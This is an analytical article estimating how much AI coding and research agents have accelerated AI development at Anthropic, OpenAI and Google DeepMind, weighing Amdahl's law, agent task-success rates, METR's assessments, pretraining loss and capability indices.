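The company also uses Claude to keep the testing system running. When something breaks, Claude investigates first, and it posts its initial analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, according to Anthropic. It sometimes gets the cause wrong at first, and the team's engineers steer it. Malhotra says agents are the only way to keep up with the amount of code other agents produce, and that handing them the tedious work leaves more time for long-term improvements.

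So some of the engineering that agents make possible goes into coping with the code they produce. A new way of selecting tests is useful work, but Anthropic would have needed it much later, if at all, if its engineers had kept merging code at the 2024 rate. The tests also use computing time even when a change is trivial, so a small fix that takes an engineer one minute can cost the company much more than that minute of work.

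## How much of AI research the models can do

An agent could write every line of code in a research project and still do only a small part of the research. For example, a researcher who hopes to train a model on less data has to decide that the problem is worth several weeks, think of a method, write the code, run it on expensive chips, work out what the results mean and convince colleagues to adopt the method.

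Epoch AI divided AI research and development into six phases, drawing on O*NET, a system for classifying work. OpenAI used these phases in its September 2026 report to sort the work its researchers give to agents.

| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
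| Run | Training runs, evaluations, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside the company |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Nearly all coding belongs to the build phase, so the AI-written share of code says little about the other five.

### What faster coding can do

Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and agents make that part ten times as fast. The coding now takes 1.6 hours and the other work still takes 24, so the researcher finishes the week's work in 25.6 hours, about 1.56 times as fast as before.

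Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors. If a share p of the time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s of its old time, so:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.4 and s is 10, so the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.64, or 1.56. If coding took no time, p/s would be zero and the speedup would be 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. A researcher whose coding is already ten times as fast would therefore gain very little more from a better coding agent.

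One could reply that agents now do more than write code. Amdahl's law also covers this case, because the new total time is the sum of the new times for each phase. The hours and speedups below are invented.

| Phase | Hours before | Times as fast | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Design | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Build | 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Run | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Analyze | 6 | 3 | 2 |
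| Communicate | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole week | 40 | 2.7 | 14.8 |

Modest help outside the build phase raises the speedup from 1.56 to 2.7, far more than perfect coding could add. Deciding what to do then takes up 27% of the researcher's time, up from 10%. Because deciding still takes as long as before, the speedup could not exceed ten even if every other phase took no time.

The table leaves out time spent managing the agents, which was about 22% of working time at Anthropic in August 2026. If it took the same share of the invented researcher's time, the week's work would take about 19 hours and the speedup would fall to 2.1.

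Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, because it treats the mix of work as fixed. A researcher who can run five experiments with the effort one used to take may test all five ideas instead of spending a day choosing between them. But this only works if there are enough chips to run all five experiments.

### What researchers hand to agents

OpenAI measured its agents' work in each phase by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the tokens agents wrote.

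Agents do help outside the build phase, which the reply to Amdahl's law depends on. But tokens measure value no better than lines of code do. The decision to stop a training run and try another idea may fit in one sentence, so planning would produce few tokens even if agents did a lot of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence than token counts that agents do little of the deciding.

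Agents run for much longer than they used to. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours than their agents did. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, from OpenAI's November report. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged at least four.

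An agent-workday is not worth as much as a person's workday. An agent adds a full agent-workday even if it watches a training run all night and finds nothing wrong, or spends eight hours on the wrong bug. The 5.7 figure is also an average, and a few people use agents far more than their colleagues do.

AI use varies widely among researchers. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. By October these figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These amounts are what an outside customer would pay, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. OpenAI cautions that part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models or from changes in how the models and their software behave. The fourfold rise in the median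 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers got four times as much help.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026 the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. That number rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so it is unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to agents. In all these figures, "researcher" means everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

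### How often agents finish a research task

The agents' success rate is more informative than how long they run. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents finished 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the sessions and judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI used the estimated time a person would need as a stand-in for difficulty. It counted only tasks whose real outcome could be found and left out those where the classifier was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method to compare March with October, so the later success rates may not be comparable with those in the September report.

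Leaving out uncertain cases is sensible, but it probably raises the success rate. Outcomes are easiest to establish when a program either runs or crashes, and agents do best on that kind of work. It is harder to tell whether an agent correctly explained a strange result, so such tasks are more likely to be left out.

The percentages also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If they delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23% of all such tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledges that what researchers delegate may have changed between March and October.

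Suppose, for illustration, that agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. In March researchers delegate 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, and the agents complete 22. By October the researchers have learned what agents are good at, so they delegate 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and the agents complete 46. The success rate has more than doubled because the researchers delegated a larger share of easy tasks.

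On the other hand, the figures would understate the agents' improvement if the tasks within each time band also became harder. OpenAI's September report says that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. Models improved greatly on fixed tests over the same period, so better delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Success also varies with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents completed 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. This code has to be fast as well as correct, and work across many chips. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which would account for some of the difference. A model may well write nearly all of the inference and serving code while an engineer repeatedly corrects its approach.

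TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, wrongly treats the 25% unaided success rate as a 75% failure rate. The other 75% also includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If exactly half of successes needed help, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean a total success rate of 70%.

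Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. Delegating it to an agent takes half an hour for instructions and checking, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. At March's success rate of 23%, the researcher spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, which saves little time. The average falls to 2.1 hours at October's 46%, and to 1.1 hours at the 79% for monitoring. These estimates are pessimistic, since a short correction often rescues a failing attempt and the researcher can do something else while the agent works. Even so, delegating saves almost an hour per task at 46%, so people might suddenly start to delegate a kind of task when the success rate is still below half.

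OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents can meet that definition and still need frequent help. In October, they finished about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and the rate for tasks of several days is probably lower.

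Anthropic tries to measure the share of its research and development that AI does, counting work nobody delegates to AI in the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three figures that AI developers should publish. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights each task based on human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

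If the 26% had taken people no time and the rest had taken as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still supervise the work it does lead. The rise within six months is more striking than the level, although a model's rating of its own contribution may be unreliable.

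### Tests with a fixed goal

Data from daily work reflect both the models' abilities and people's choices about how to use them. A test that gives every model the same task avoids this problem. Anthropic runs such a test whenever it releases a model. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

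In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The comparison between models is sound because they all started with the same code, and it shows a huge improvement in 11 months. But the result doesn't mean that Claude can make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have already spent years removing waste from the real training code. The result also doesn't mean that Claude is 13 times as good as the human, who might have found many more improvements in a month.

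Models have also become good at repeating other people's research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can take a published paper's code and data, rerun the analysis and get the same results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Much of the run phase is this kind of work, such as installing the right software and finding out why a program won't start.

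In both tests, people had chosen the goal and a computer could check the result. Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project it published in April 2026. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another.

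Anthropic scored the work by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% accuracy, a method that reached 70% would close half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. Two people work about 80 hours in a week, so the agents spent around ten times as long on the problem, and the percentages are not a like-for-like comparison. But at about $22.50 an hour, the agents were much cheaper than AI researchers.

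Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. This is a serious weakness, because small experiments are meant to teach something that holds at a larger scale. Agents trying hundreds of variations against one score may find a method that suits that score and little else. Human researchers do this too, but a good one would suspect it and test the method elsewhere early. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which were a large part of the intellectual work.

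### Tests of judgement

Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a good next step, using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had investigated open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

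Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic points out that the comparison was unfair to the researcher, since it chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. As a check, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

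If every moment in research resembled one of these two sets, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher was going wrong at more than about 68% of them. Good researchers presumably go wrong less often than that, so the test gives no reason to let the model choose every step. It is better evidence for using the model as an adviser, since a researcher can ignore its suggestions when they are worse and might avoid some wasted work.

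The increase from 51% to 64% is probably real, but with only 129 moments, chance could account for several points of it. The judge was also a Claude model, and it may have rated suggestions higher if they resembled its own.

METR has also begun to test judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, because the old set had become too easy for the best models.

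The models continued to improve exponentially on tasks whose results a computer can check but did much worse on tasks that called for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

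The result for evaluations matters for AI research because researchers routinely design them. METR's staff were well placed to judge evaluations, although they may have high standards and particular tastes. The update covers public models, and AI developers have stronger unreleased ones. Still, a score of zero on such a common task is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models can do everything in AI research except the rare strokes of genius.

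### Whether judgement is the real bottleneck

Anthropic's staff still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The company acknowledges the objection that these decisions are the most important part of research, and that unless Claude can make them, it is a capable assistant that could not drive AI progress on its own.

Its answer is that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is very good at this kind of work. This is a plausible description of most AI research. But small steps also require judgement, because a failure usually has several possible causes and researchers don't have time to investigate them all. METR's evaluations and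 Anthropic's own 127 moments tested this everyday judgement, and the models did poorly on both.

Anthropic also argues that research would keep speeding up even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because setting the direction is only a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 20 times. But Anthropic gives no source for the fraction, and it would not stay small, because somebody has to decide which results to believe when agents produce ten times as many.

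Checking results takes work even in mathematics, where a computer can check proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 because of a sign error, the day after releasing them. OpenAI revised 14 others on the day of the withdrawal.

Amdahl's law is also only about time, and a decision can matter far more than the time it takes. If half the projects one researcher picks are useful, and only a tenth of another's are, the first will produce five times as many useful results with the same agents. Faster agents would multiply both researchers' output equally, so this ratio would not change.

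The larger disagreement is over whether models will learn judgement. Anthropic suggests that they might, as they eventually learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. It regards the increase from 51% to 64% as an early sign, but says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce this ability.

Models' research judgement will probably improve more slowly than their coding and mathematics. Developers have improved those skills through reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score each attempt. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, but it takes months to find out whether a research direction was a good one, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. Collecting enough examples is therefore difficult, though possible. Developers also have records of how thousands of past experiments turned out, and could train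 models to predict such results.

In interviews for OpenAI's November report, the company's researchers gave mixed assessments of its agents. They criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pre-training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

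There is therefore strong evidence that models currently have worse research judgement than good researchers, but weak evidence that this will last. The two Astra models came out only months apart, and people who work with the agents daily already describe a change between them.

### What limited computing power changes

The supply of chips matters to both sides of this dispute. Most ideas in AI research need an experiment, and a training run that occupies a thousand chips for two days takes that long whether a person or a model planned it. Even models with good judgement would therefore have to wait for their experiments to finish. If good judgement remains rare, a shortage of chips makes it more valuable, because each badly chosen experiment uses up computing power that a better one needed.

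Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model to show how much this could matter. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, treats researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments as about equally important in finding better ways to train models. In that case:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power)

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, they make discoveries only twice as fast. A tenfold increase in labour makes discovery about 3.2 times as fast. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula has no upper limit, since more labour always helps a little. It suits a laboratory where researchers can compensate for a lack of chips by thinking harder, running smaller experiments or stopping bad runs early. If some experiments have to be large, the speedup does have a limit.

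Nobody knows whether labour and computing power are equally important, but a survey in OpenAI's November report gives a hint. The 101 respondents were asked what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If the two losses would be equally damaging, computing power has a weight of about 0.59 and labour about 0.41. Four times the labour would then make discovery about 1.8 times as fast.

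The same answers give a rough idea of how much the agents help. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each does about 1.67 times as much. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers estimated in March. But the true gain could be larger, because people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues even hypothetically, and they may have imagined falling back on older agents rather than having none.

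OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that its researchers had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. After early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted work on it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used about 85% of the freed chips for experiments on other models. If they had been short of ideas rather than chips, more of the chips would have sat idle.

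OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. Anthropic makes a similar point about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. It expects that the pace would then depend on computing power and on how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently.

Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If agents find a way to run the same experiment with half the computing power, researchers can run twice as many. Agents can also reduce wasted computing power by detecting overnight that a run has failed, a kind of monitoring that OpenAI's agents already do well. But agents also use chips, so at a company short of computing power, every hour an agent runs leaves less for experiments.

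AI companies hold the best evidence on whether a shortage of chips is already slowing research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic's research in detail in the autumn of 2026 and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that conclusion or how close the company is to running short of chips.

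## Whether AI progress has sped up inside the developers

If coding agents have made AI research much faster, models should be improving faster than they used to. The rate of improvement is a better test than counts of lines of code or experiments, because the research is meant to produce better models. It is also harder to interpret, since models were already improving quickly before agents could do much, and the developers were buying more chips and hiring more people the whole time.

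To look for a speed-up, a researcher first needs one measure of each model's capability. A capability index provides this by combining scores from many benchmarks. A single benchmark soon stops separating the best models because they all score close to 100%, but the index includes harder benchmarks that still separate them. The researcher then plots each model's score against its date, fits a line to the older models and checks whether the newer ones lie above it.

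If they do, progress has sped up, but AI may not be the reason. The old line already reflects growing budgets, so the researcher has to check whether chips and staff have been growing faster than before, and allow for that. Different causes can look the same from outside. In Ajeya Cotra's formula, the rate of discovery is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, so a company makes discoveries twice as fast if it doubles both its staff and its chips, or if its existing staff become four times as productive with the same chips.

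Timing helps tell such cases apart. If agents caused a speed-up, it should have started some time after they became useful and should be larger at developers that rely on them more.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

The clearest evidence against a large effect comes from Google DeepMind's General Capability Index, which covers 123 models and 92 benchmarks. According to the company's Gemini 4 Argon report, the index rose steadily for two years, by about 0.1 points a month.

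The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures suggesting that, in that time, the share of DeepMind's code changes done mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. If faster coding quickly led to better models, the index should have started to rise faster.

But a recent change would be slow to show up in the index. The index rose by 0.1 points a month, or about 2.4 points in two years. If DeepMind's rate of progress had doubled in the last three months, the index would be only 0.3 points above its earlier trend, which might be hard to distinguish from the scatter between models. The steady trend is good evidence against a large speed-up in 2025 and weaker evidence about the summer of 2026.

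Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organizational investment. That explanation is plausible, given that its parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, but it is untested because nobody trained a second Argon on a smaller budget for comparison.

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International. The article paraphrases him, so his exact claim is uncertain.

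His statement and the report can both be true. The article uses the phrase for AI that helps scientists build its successors, and the report also found that agents did a lot of this work with people steering them. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, DeepMind may need that help just to keep up its old pace. The timing also differs, since the report's data on code changes end in September and Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But more frequent launches don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can spread the same improvements over more releases.

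The two accounts do conflict if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had already made DeepMind's research much faster by September. In that case the report deserves more weight, because it includes a measurement.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic sign of a speed-up is in OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss. This loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text in pretraining, before reinforcement learning turns it into a useful assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the record in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

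Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token, including "chocolate". The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right one:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the right token)

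A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

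GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%. A year of progress at the old rate would raise this to just under 42%, and a year at the new rate to about 47.5%. Under standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power, each further drop takes more of it than the last, so a slowdown was expected.

The drop is too large to dismiss, but it has a good explanation that doesn't involve agents. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its staff had found in the meantime and then used chips it previously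 couldn't use well.

OpenAI's data fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Part of the 2026 drop in perplexity therefore only recovered a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger and more expensive model.

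A long stall followed by a rapid recovery also inflates the ratio between the two rates. METR's two slopes imply that the loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the four years to November 2026, a little over twice the rate before the break and a third of the rate after it. If the recovery mostly used up stored improvements, the loss should soon fall more slowly. An internal model that METR left out of its calculation continues the decline, so there was no sign of a slowdown by November, but OpenAI may still have been using up stored improvements.

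OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artifact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if the figures are not corrected for this, GPT-4o and its successors look worse than they should compared with GPT-4. That would understate the improvement before the February 2026 break, though it would not create the break itself. If the loss actually fell by 0.044 a year before the break, it fell 3.5 times as fast afterward, not 7.1 times.

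Testing the models on code could also mislead, because developers have put more code into their training data, and a model trained on more code may predict it better without having improved as much at anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this with 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Models that predicted code well also predicted other text well, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. This is reassuring, but OpenAI's private code may give different results from Ivanov's public samples. For instance, if OpenAI's models wrote some of that private code, newer models trained on similar code might predict it unusually well.

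Better data can lower the loss whether a person or an agent prepares it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's best public data with each year's best public methods, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Choosing and filtering data involves a lot of routine programming, which agents do well. But this work produced large gains before agents could help with it, so a sudden improvement in OpenAI's data would not by itself be evidence that AI caused it.

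Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. His clearest examples are OpenAI's models, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

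| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 came mostly from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models therefore became much more capable while its loss record was almost flat, so the sevenfold change in 2026 doesn't mean they began improving seven times as fast. Among Ivanov's open models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall, which suggests how much progress loss doesn't measure.

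Agents probably did not start the drop. A model released in early 2026 depended on research from 2025, and even in March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than a quarter of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Agents may have contributed to the later part of the drop, since OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with helping to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

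### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A measure that covers finished models from many companies avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines dozens of benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. Distances on that scale depend on the statistical method, so progress that looks steady on this index could appear to speed up or slow down on another.

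Growth in the best ECI score had already sped up once before coding agents were useful. Epoch AI found that it became about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

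So a new training method can nearly double the rate of progress on such an index without help from agents. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Benchmarks contain a lot of programming and mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later, so the high score is less likely to be a fluke.

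Fable 5.2's lead over the trend depends on the slope used. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024. Adding 14 points a year gives about 169 for November 2026, which would put Fable 5.2, at 174, five points or about four months ahead. But Ivanov cites a slope of 16.6 points a year from Epoch AI's method, which gives 174 and therefore no lead. If that slope was calculated using the newest models, it may itself reflect the speed-up.

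A comparison over one year gives a similar result. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher, which is 1.4 times the usual yearly gain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the gain could be anywhere from about 16 points to about 22, even before accounting for the uncertainty in Fable 5.2's score. The ECI suggests that progress sped up somewhat in 2026, but it gives little support to the idea that progress became several times as fast.

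Todd reviewed the evidence in May 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and argued that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Todd also looked at the price of computing power, which should rise if better methods make each chip more useful faster than manufacturers can supply more chips. Prices may have been rising, but the large number of people who had started to use agents could also have pushed them up, so prices are a weak guide to the pace of research.

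The capability index in OpenAI's November report tracks the goal of the company's research more closely than the report's counts of code and experiments do. But the index, like the ECI, could rise because of agents, more chips or a new training method.

### Anthropic's faster trend

The strongest evidence that AI has sped up progress comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

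METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which can include models the company has not released. The results appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
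| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's models may have improved unusually fast, or the index may have scored Anthropic's older models too low, overstating the gain since then. METR also considers the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

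Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that training runs did not simply get bigger more quickly. Information that Anthropic released a month later supports this. Faisal reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better methods must therefore have contributed a great deal. But Anthropic could have found them by using more chips for experiments or hiring more people, as well as by using AI.

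METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic's models would be improving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI raises that to twice the old rate. By Cotra's formula, staff would have to be about 2.8 times as productive to have that effect with the same chips. That is believable, since it is well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's researchers reported in March. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

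Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than double in an August document. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

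The best objection is that coding agents may not have caused Anthropic's speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not roughly double until late 2025. Each company has had one such speed-up, and both may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

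This explanation is simpler than METR's, and it accounts for why progress in the best models overall did not speed up twice by the same amount. But Anthropic was already improving its models after pretraining well before late 2025. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic released them between June 2024 and February 2025, so the gain was about 15 points a year, close to its overall rate before the speed-up. Reinforcement learning could still explain the change if Anthropic began to use far more of it in late 2025.

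The break may also have been partly a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and suspects that scores rose suddenly with Claude Mythos, a larger class of model, and then grew faster than before. The data fit this pattern quite well if the slope after Mythos is 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump from a bigger model raises the average rate for a year but doesn't indicate how fast scores will rise the next year, whereas a steeper slope might continue.

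### The AI Futures Project's forecast

People's forecasts depend heavily on how they interpret these data. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down a great deal. Before the update, the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

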